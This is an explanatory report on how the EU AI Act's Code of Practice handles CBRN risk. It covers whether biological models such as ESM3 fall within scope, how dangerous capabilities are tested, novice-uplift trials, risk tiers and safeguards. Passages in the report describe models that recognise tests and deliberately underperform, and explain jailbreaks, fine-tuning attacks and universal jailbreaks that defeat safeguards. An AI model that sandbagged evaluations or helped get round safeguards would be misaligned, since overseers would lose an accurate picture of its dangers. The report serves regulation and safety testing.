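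*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That looks like a mistake, since the developer gives a figure of this size for the largest version. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. With about a seventieth of the parameters, the smallest version would need roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to process the same data. The correction matters because the smallest version is the one people can download.

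A second example is ESMC, a related family of models that produces numerical representations of proteins that other models can build on. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the model card, lists the training compute of the 6-billion-parameter version as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes, almost 11 times | About 11% |
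| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2.37 × 10^23 | Yes, more than twice | About 2.4% |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.5 × 10^22 (estimate) | No | About 0.15% |

The two larger models meet the compute part of the general-purpose criterion but not the output part, unless protein sequences count as language. The downloadable version of ESM3 probably meets neither. All three were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

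So Hopkins's two proposals would not by themselves bring these models under the CBRN entry. If the AI Office agreed that ESM3 was general-purpose, its provider would mainly have to supply documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The provider would have to assess weapons risk only if the Commission also designated the model as having capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

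The criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, though the words would also suit a large general model that handles DNA. The harder problem is how to judge whether a protein model is equivalent to a leading chatbot, since the chatbot does thousands of things that the protein model cannot, though the protein model is far better at a few things. "Impact" is probably the easier ground for a designation, but the Commission would need evidence of it.

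### The case for a narrower scope

There are good reasons not to extend the chapter to biological models. Its chairs and vice-chairs wrote it with a small number of leading general models in mind. In their statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The three mandatory assessments other than CBRN would also be almost pointless for a model that outputs protein sequences.

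The evidence of danger from these models is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective and that they did not measure anything. They cite some researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk and others who expect AI to help attackers considerably. Their analysis used the downloadable version of ESM3. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed virus data from that version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. These removals weaken the case against this version and show that a developer can take precautions without an EU duty, although other developers may not do so.

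The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Tools built for one task continue to outperform them at that task. These results are a reason not to exaggerate what models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 can do, but they do not show that the Act covers the right models. If narrow tools are the most capable, a law that selects models by their generality will miss them even if the Commission accepts everything Hopkins proposes.

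The position may also change as developers train larger models. Biohub's post *ESM Cambrian* reports that the performance of its ESMC models kept improving predictably up to 6 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models would perform better still. Researchers outside the law already call such models "general-purpose". Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in a category of that name with leading language models. The label has no legal force, but it makes the Commission's narrower use of the term look less natural.

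The Code covers biological tools indirectly. Appendix 1.3 counts access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of systemic risk. If a leading chatbot can operate a protein-design model for a user who could not do so alone, the chatbot's provider should include this in its CBRN assessment. That covers much of the danger from beginners, but not the danger that most worries Hopkins, which is an expert who downloads the biological model and runs it directly.

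### Possible remedies

In May 2026, Qureshi and colleagues still treated the Commission's July 2025 criterion as current. They cited Hopkins but mentioned no reply from the AI Office, and they concluded that the Act did not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3.

They discuss four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 directly, after accepting that it is general-purpose. They consider this the easiest short-term step and would combine it with a revision of the guidelines, which the Commission can make on its own. Legislators could instead amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be slow, but it is the only one of the four that fixes the underlying problem in the Act itself, because the other routes within the Act still depend on arguing that a specialised model is general-purpose.

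The fourth remedy is to use other EU laws. The EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, already cover some biotechnology but not the parameters of biological AI models. Adding them could restrict transfers to other countries, though it would not stop misuse inside the EU. The proposed European Biotech Act could include rules specifically for biological models, so that their developers would not have to assess risks unrelated to biology, such as voter manipulation.

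## What signatories must do to assess CBRN risk

Because CBRN is a specified risk, signatories do not have to identify it themselves. They must still work out how their models could contribute to harm, test the models, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code cover these steps, and Appendices 2 and 3 set the standards for the tests. In July 2025, CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

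The steps may overlap, and a signatory may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if testers find that a model is unexpectedly good at interpreting photographs of laboratory work, the signatory may need to write a new scenario.

### When the full process is necessary

Under the European Commission's chapter, a signatory must complete the full risk assessment process before placing a model on the market. It must identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. It must repeat the process whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, access to new tools, and a serious incident or near miss with a similar model.

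Better test methods can also be a reason to reassess. For example, a new kind of laboratory study could oblige a signatory to reassess an unchanged model that has been on the market for a year.

Signatories must reassess their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If a signatory changes a model enough to undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still valid.

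Between full assessments, a company only has to run lighter tests at trigger points it sets in its Framework, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more users get access. These tests can be fully automated and do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. For CBRN, a company might run a set of biology questions every few weeks during training, though these won't detect an improvement in chemistry. If the scores jump, the company has to look more closely or begin the full process.

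### Scenarios and background information

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the signatory. A useful CBRN scenario describes the actor and their aim, what they can already do, what they lack and how the model might help. To cover the whole CBRN entry, a signatory needs scenarios about trained people and accidents as well as beginners.

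The scenarios a company chooses affect how skilled its testers must be. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the scenario. A company that considers only unskilled attackers therefore lowers this minimum standard, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods still applies.

Under Measure 3.1, the signatory then gathers information that does not depend on its model. The European Commission's examples include literature reviews, records of past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews and analyses of what other models on the market can do. The market analysis is particularly useful for CBRN because it helps the signatory choose and defend a baseline for "significantly".

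Signatories must also use this information when they design the tests. If the experts say that most past attempts failed during practical laboratory work, a test of planning alone will miss the most important obstacle.

### Methods for testing a model

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations but allows many methods. The ones most relevant to CBRN have different strengths:

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
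|---|---|---|
| Question sets and benchmarks | What the model knows, quickly and cheaply | A correct answer may not help anyone do anything. |
| Task-based evaluations | Whether the model can complete a longer piece of work | The tasks usually stay on a computer. |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | How the model responds to determined misuse | Results depend heavily on the testers' skill. |
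| Human uplift studies | Whether people do better with the model than without it | They are slow and expensive, and need many participants. |
| Proxy evaluations for classified materials | Ability in fields where the real knowledge is secret | Outsiders cannot easily check how good the substitute is. |

Signatories must also do open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions, so they can find dangers that the designers of a fixed test did not think of.

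The chapter mentions proxy evaluations but does not explain them. They presumably test a model on unclassified problems that require similar knowledge and reasoning to classified ones, so that a high score suggests ability in the classified field too. The need for them is clearest for nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of the important knowledge secret. A company cannot base test questions on secrets it does not have, and an answer key would itself be sensitive. Only people with security clearance can judge how closely the unclassified problems match the classified ones.

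### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which the European Commission's glossary defines as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. A company can support it with a large enough sample, measures of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect), and blinding, so that the people marking results don't know which group they came from. It should also keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has already seen the answers to a biology test may score well without having the knowledge being tested.

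External validity means a result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Companies can show it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This is the hardest standard to meet for CBRN, because no acceptable experiment can produce a real weapon. Testers have to use harmless substitutes and stop early, both of which remove something a real attacker would face.

Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It is usually shown through peer review and repetition by an outside group. Publishing a CBRN test could inform an attacker, and the questions could end up in the training data of later models. Releasing the data, code and methods securely to the AI Office, another option in the glossary, suits these tests better.

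### Elicitation, access, staff and time

A model can look safer than it is if testers fail to bring out what it can do. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires signatories to minimise this failure, called under-elicitation. They must also minimise the risk of deception, for instance when a model recognises a test and deliberately performs worse. Techniques for doing this include giving the model more computing time to answer, connecting it to tools, rewriting prompts and training it further for the task.

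Testing must match both the model's expected use and the skills of misuse actors. If a signatory plans to sell a version that can search databases and run programs, testing the model without those tools is not enough. If anyone will be able to download the model, a realistic attacker may be able to retrain it, so testers should retrain it too.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this appendix with what eight developers reported about their own tests. It notes that Anthropic reported some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's CBRN results as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is closer than a single attempt to how a persistent person would use a chatbot.

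Testers also need suitable access to the model. Under Appendix 3.4, this includes, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version, which its developer has not trained to refuse requests. A refusal does not show what the model knows, and someone who gets past the safeguard can still obtain that knowledge. Testers may also need the model's written reasoning and its internal calculations. Because wider access makes theft easier, the European Commission's chapter requires companies to keep this access secure.

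The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The chapter lists a relevant doctorate, the design of a recognised test, or three years of work in the field as signs that someone is qualified. A team of only machine-learning engineers would not meet this standard for CBRN.

The team must have enough time, computing power and engineering support, including help to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The right period depends on the risk and how new the method is. Twenty business days is plenty for a question set, but too short for a large study of people working in a laboratory.

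### Independent external evaluators

In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk (Appendix 3.5). Unlike the third draft, the final text does not delay the start of this external evaluation duty.

The requirements for evaluators' expertise and confidentiality are much the same as in the third draft. The signatory must give evaluators the same standard of access, time and resources as its own team. It may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without express permission if doing so would undermine the evaluation. This restriction is useful for CBRN evaluations because a company that kept the questions could prepare its next model for them.

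The duty to appoint qualified evaluators keeps two exceptions from the third draft. It does not apply to models that count as "similarly safe or safer", or to signatories that search early for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 business days, and the signatory must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. A missing evaluation still counts as extra uncertainty.

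The second exception is hard to police without agreement on who is qualified. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts to a workshop, planned for 15 July, to help develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. The AI Office later presented a report on the subject, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Until clear standards exist, a company can reject a small biosecurity group for lacking experience in testing models, and the AI Office may struggle to object.

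The AI Office has also asked experts about "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a separate workshop. The term usually means that outside evaluators work inside the company. This could ease the problem of access, though evaluators who work alongside its staff for months may find it harder to stay independent.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

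The other exception, in Appendix 2, lets a signatory compare its new model with a safe reference model. A new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three criteria:

- After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
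- The signatory knows of no difference, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" slightly overstates the requirement, since the signatory needs only quick benchmarks and an absence of known problems. If the signatory has no good chemistry benchmark, a new model could be more dangerous in that field and still pass the comparison.

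The rule is still reasonable for many releases. A company that makes a smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot would learn little from repeating every external test. But if a new flagship model is clearly better at biology than its predecessor, the company cannot use that predecessor as a reference for CBRN.

The reference model must normally have been through the full process, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The European Commission's chapter waives both conditions for a model that was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. The signatory must still know enough about this older model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A signatory can use another company's model as the reference if it has the model's parameters and all the other information needed for a full assessment.

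Under this provision, a model nobody has assessed under the Code can excuse a newer one from external testing. One argument for this is that a new model adds little risk if it is no more capable than one already available, but the older model is not necessarily safe. Claude Opus 4, for instance, was on the market before the cut-off. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's own trials, and that this contributed to stricter safety measures for Opus 4. Anthropic could argue that those measures make Opus 4 an acceptable reference, but it would then have to show that the newer model's safeguards were about as good.

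Small increases could add up here too, as with the baseline for "significantly". The chapter does not make clear whether a model exempted from external evaluation under this rule can become the reference for the next one. It requires a wide safety margin to account for measurement errors and uncertainty about the reference model, which reduces this danger but does not limit the total increase.

If the reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on the market during that time unless the signatory has other reasons to restrict it.

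### Risk modelling and estimates

Under Measure 3.3, the signatory describes the pathways through which a risk could materialise. This modelling connects test scores to harm, since the scores do not measure how likely an attack is. It must build on the scenarios and use the information from all earlier steps. Cybersecurity engineers call similar work threat modelling.

Measure 3.4 then requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can express the result as a probability distribution, a pair of ratings in a risk matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility makes sense because a precise figure based on guesses can be misleading. But it also makes companies' estimates hard to compare, since one company's "moderate" may be another's "high".

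### A worked example

Suppose a company is preparing to release Larkspur, a fictional chatbot available only through the company's own service. The scenario is about an untrained person who wants to cause a disease outbreak. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What the company does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes a person with a general science education, no laboratory training and several months to spend | The skill level that its tests must match |
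| Background information | Studies past cases and interviews 12 experts | About four such people a year would make a serious attempt without Larkspur, and most would fail at laboratory work |
| Evaluations | Tests a version without safeguards, then runs a study in which 60 novices do harmless laboratory work | Larkspur beats experts on written questions; novices who use it succeed about one and a half times as often, with wide uncertainty |
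| Risk modelling | Divides the attempt into planning, production and use | A chance of success for each stage, with and without Larkspur |

The company bases the figures for the model on its test results and the experts' judgement. "Without Larkspur" means using the other tools people already have, including other chatbots.

| Stage | Chance of success without Larkspur | With Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
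| Planning | 50% | 80% |
| Production | 2% | 3% |
| Use | 10% | 10% |
| All three stages | 0.1% | 0.24% |

The last row comes from multiplying the three stages. With Larkspur, for example, 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

The company also thinks that easy access to advice would lead a fifth person to try each year. Without Larkspur, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 4 × 0.1% = 0.4%. With Larkspur, it is about 5 × 0.24% = 1.2%. Multiplying is accurate enough here because the chances are so small. Before safeguards, Larkspur therefore adds about 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack.

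The figure for production is uncertain. If it is between 2% and 5% with Larkspur, the added risk is between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. The company might report its estimate as "probability: low, about 0.8% a year, range 0.4–1.6%; severity: very high". In the next stage, the company considers whether this risk is acceptable and how much safeguards reduce it.

This result is much less precise than it looks. The fifth person accounts for 0.24 of the 0.8 points, and no test of the model can establish whether that person exists. The calculation also assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. Still, it shows where better evidence would help. Whether Larkspur helps people in a laboratory matters much more than its large lead on written questions.

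### Monitoring after release

Some of the missing evidence becomes available only when people use the model. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information that could change their view of the risk. The European Commission lists methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, studies with outside researchers, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage records. A signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too.

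Larkspur's company could look for accounts that persistently ask about dangerous biology and use what it finds to revise its guess of five attempts a year. It would have to be careful, because a student or vaccine researcher can look much like an attacker. A company that lets people download its model has less evidence because it cannot see what happens on their computers, but it could still watch public forums for signs of misuse.

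As in the third draft, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. The access duty does not apply to models that are similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. They can delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, and CBRN findings seem the most likely to qualify.

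The practical details of assessment are still developing. The Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a forum for applying the Code consistently, discussed them on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with data on real use. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal information requests, in August 2026, covered monitoring and external evaluations, among other subjects.

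### The largest laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to both leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

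The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

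| Result | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as favourable to the AI group as the one observed if the models made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, the models had no detectable effect on the main measure. They may have helped with growing cells, which the AI group also did about six days sooner.

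However, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, but better evidence against a very large effect, at least for ordinary novices using the models of that time.

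Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and they did each task separately. However, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests), so these do not explain the poor results. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

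This study is strong in several respects by the Code's standards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. However, the trial fell short on statistical power, which the Code gives as an example of evidence for internal validity.

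The trial also took much longer than 20 business days. The sessions took nearly twice that, not counting recruitment and analysis, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and participants began using it. A company that required this kind of evidence before every release would have to delay its models by months or rely on results from older ones.

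### Why computer-based tests give a different answer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study of similar models the same month. Their novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours, but only on computers. With AI models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

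The two studies can both be right, because a chatbot can often answer a written question, but a person working in a laboratory must also recognise bad answers and carry out good ones. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching someone. A signatory that relied only on written tests could therefore greatly overestimate how much its model helps beginners.

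Testing with novices could also underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. This makes the Code's elicitation rule hard to apply, because a tester who matches a typical novice will use the model badly, but a determined attacker has months to improve. The safer choice is to test with skilled users as well and report both results.

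The computer-based study also has weaknesses. It had 57 participants in two groups, 10 without a science or engineering background and 47 with one. Participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. In one comparison, the researchers gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer, which can understate its capabilities. The Code calls for engineering support to deal with refusals, which is meant to prevent this.

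Newer models may perform better in both settings, or people may have become better at using them. Both studies mainly tested models from the first half of 2025, so they can't show whether either has happened. Signatories releasing models in late 2026 can use the same methods, but they need new results.

The remaining uncertainty greatly affects an estimate such as Larkspur's. If its company multiplied the invented 2% chance of production by the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62, the added risk would run from about 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year. One input accounts for that ninefold difference. The trial also measured success on typical tasks rather than a whole stage of an attack.

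### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Both studies were about biology, so neither can support a conclusion about chemical, radiological or nuclear risk. A nuclear weapon depends on material that governments guard closely, and a chemical attack involves different skills and hazards from growing a virus.

The Code requires evaluations to be appropriate to the systemic risk, and its CBRN entry covers all four fields. It does not expressly require a separate test for each field, but a signatory that tested only biology would have trouble justifying a conclusion about CBRN as a whole. Signatories could use a lighter test where that is enough to rule out a danger. For nuclear risks, they may need a government's help to check whether a proxy test measures the right things.

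The AI Office is also paying for research on preventing misuse across all four fields. The research non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that the Office had chosen it for this work. Signatories must assess their own models without waiting for the results. Where they lack good tests, they have to rely more on expert judgement and allow a wider margin for error.

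## Deciding whether CBRN risk is acceptable, and reducing it

Larkspur's fictional developer estimated that the model, without safeguards, would add about 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. The Code sets no numerical limit on this added risk. Under Commitment 4, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead only if its model meets them. Commitments 5 and 6 cover the safeguards that can reduce the risk.

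### Risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to describe and justify its criteria in its Framework. For CBRN these must include systemic risk tiers, which have to meet three conditions in the European Commission's chapter:

- Each tier describes what a model can do. The company may add other elements, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
- The tier is measurable. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague, but a study can test whether novices complete a set laboratory task twice as often with the model.
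- There is at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Under the last condition, a company whose model reaches its only CBRN tier has to define a higher one. Otherwise, the model's successors could become far more capable without any consequence under the Framework.

The Framework must describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier. Reaching a tier does not by itself make a model's risk unacceptable, but it commits the company to putting those safeguards in place before proceeding. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, formulated this kind of conditional commitment before the Code existed, in early 2023, with help from outside advisers, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies contain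 capability thresholds. Under the Code, companies must also justify such thresholds to a regulator.

The company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. This is useful for CBRN because some safeguards take a long time to build. A company that expects to reach the next tier in six months should already be working on the security for it.

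Finally, the company must explain how its tiers ensure that both CBRN risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable. The chapter does not define "acceptable" or explain how to combine CBRN risk with other risks, such as manipulation.

### The safety margin

When a signatory applies its criteria for acceptable risk, it must include a safety margin that accounts for three problems. The model may improve after the assessment, for instance when it gets new tools. The tests may have missed some of its abilities. The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents them or turns them off.

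The chapter sets no size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, so a company that has underestimated its models before should leave a wider margin. The severity of CBRN harm is another reason for a wide margin.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample that companies can copy, suggests how to do this. Its first version, written for the third draft of the Code, uses percentage margins where a company can calibrate its tests well, with larger margins for more severe risks. Where a company cannot, the sample relies on expert judgement, cautious development milestones and more effort to bring out the model's abilities. Companies cannot yet calibrate most CBRN tests well, because nobody knows how far a score on a biology test can be from the real danger.

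### METR's biological and chemical tiers

METR adapted the sample to the final text in August 2025 and revised it again in November. Its CBRN section defines one tier in full and describes a second that companies could add:

| | First tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Give expert-level, interactive guidance that significantly improves non-experts' chances with chemical or biological weapons able to kill more than 100 people | Raise experts' abilities to the level of a leading state weapons programme |
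| How to measure it | Compare its scores on biology benchmarks with those of models that developers already treat as possibly this capable | No method given |
| Closest part of the Code's CBRN entry | Lower barriers to entry | Greater impact |

METR notes that the second tier becomes compulsory once a company decides that its models have reached the first. This follows from the Code's rule that there must always be one tier that the models have not reached.

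A model that scores about as well as the reference models on the benchmarks is presumed to have reached the first tier unless other evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence of this kind, but too few of its participants succeeded for it to rebut the presumption.

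METR's scale covers less than the Code's CBRN entry. It leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people. Since August 2025 it has also left out nuclear weapons because, METR argues, AI models could not overcome the extreme difficulty of obtaining the material. Both arguments may be right, but a signatory that copies the scale would have to make them in its own Framework. The Code's entry also sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers accidents, which the tier's wording leaves out.

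METR presents the sample as a drafting aid. In the November version, METR says it does not believe the sample is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company that only filled in the blanks would probably not meet that requirement.

### How the same test result can lead to different decisions

Suppose two fictional companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a model with the same test results as Larkspur. The models beat experts on written biology questions. Novices who use them succeed at harmless laboratory work 1.5 times as often as novices without them, with a plausible range of 1 to 2.5. Both companies use two tiers like METR's, but they measure the first tier differently. The numbers are again invented.

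| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The first tier begins when | The model matches experts on written questions | Novices succeed at least twice as often in the laboratory |
| Safety margin | Uses the top of its range for the added risk, 1.6 percentage points a year | Lowers the laboratory threshold by 20%, from 2 to 1.6 |
| Has the model reached the tier? | Yes | No, because 1.5 is below 1.6 |
| Decision | No general release until safeguards reduce the added risk to 0.1 percentage points a year | General release with the company's usual safeguards |

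Both companies have read their results correctly. Alder's test is cheap to run and cautious, though it may lead Alder to hold back a model that would help very few people in a laboratory. Birch's test is closer to the actual harm but much less certain. If Birch had used a margin of 30% instead of 20%, its threshold would have been 1.4 and its model would have reached the tier. The AI Office could reasonably ask Birch why it thinks 20% is enough when the top of its range, 2.5, is well above the threshold.

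Published policies differ in a similar way. METR found that the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike those of most other developers. If both fictional models had written scores close to those of the reference models, METR's presumption would put them in the first tier. Birch would then have to argue that its laboratory result outweighed its written scores.

### Going ahead or holding back

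Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The rule therefore applies inside the company before any customer has access. It also applies if the signatory can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

In either case the company must fix the problem before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict it through licences or rules on use, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market. It must add safeguards as needed and then repeat the assessment. If Alder installs a filter, it must therefore show that the risk is acceptable with the filter in place before it releases its model.

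Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a company planning an open release has reason to use a wider safety margin. METR's sample does not allow an open release of any model in the first tier.

The company makes the final decision. In its first sample, METR made independent verification a condition for accepting risk in high-stakes cases. The Code requires outside testing, but outside testers cannot veto the decision. The Framework only has to describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence it.

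### Safeguards against CBRN misuse

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate to the risk and gives eight examples. Four of them matter most for CBRN:

| Safeguard | How it reduces the risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model never learns some of the dangerous material. | It may gain the knowledge later, and useful science may be lost too. |
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests. | The ability remains in the model. |
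| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous questions and answers. | The company can't enforce them on a copy that someone else runs. |
| Staged access | Only vetted users get the riskiest abilities at first. | Vetting is slow and can miss someone with bad intentions. |

Data filtering is the only one of the four that acts before the model has the dangerous knowledge, which makes it attractive for models that people will download. But its effect may be temporary. In August 2025, METR's sample recommended filtering to help "prevent" a model from reaching the first tier, but by November METR had changed "prevent" to "delay".

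Refusals and filters work on individual requests, but METR points out that many questions about chemistry and biology have both legitimate and illegitimate uses. Vetting customers avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on who is asking. In METR's sample, only customers who have passed an identity check can use a model's advanced chemical and biological abilities. The company can send such requests from everyone else to a weaker model and still let them use the stronger one for other work. METR would also require the check for customers who could substantially increase those abilities with their own data.

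Under the Code, staged access can also mean widening access over time as a company learns from monitoring. METR recommends setting clear criteria for moving from one stage to the next and keeping the ability to restrict access again. Monitoring can lead a company to ban a user or alert the police, but METR warns that this may happen only after serious harm.

### Robustness under adversarial pressure

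A safeguard that works on ordinary users may fail against someone trying to defeat it. Measure 5.1 therefore requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) and fine-tuning attacks (using further training to weaken safeguards). The robustness required depends partly on how the company releases the model, since customers of an online service can fine-tune the model only if the company allows it.

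Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more a decision to release depends on it. They must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already defeated it, and how likely it is to become less effective. For the first tier, METR's sample requires that thousands of hours of expert testing fail to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards in general. Such testing cannot prove that no universal jailbreak exists, so the safety margin has to cover that possibility.

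Alder's case shows why companies should test safeguards together. Suppose its filters remove 80% of the added risk. The top of its range falls from 1.6 to 0.32 percentage points a year, still more than three times its limit of 0.1. Alder then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, which on its own would remove 70%. If the two safeguards fail independently, together they leave 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the risk. The top of the range is then 1.6 × 0.06 = 0.096, just under the limit.

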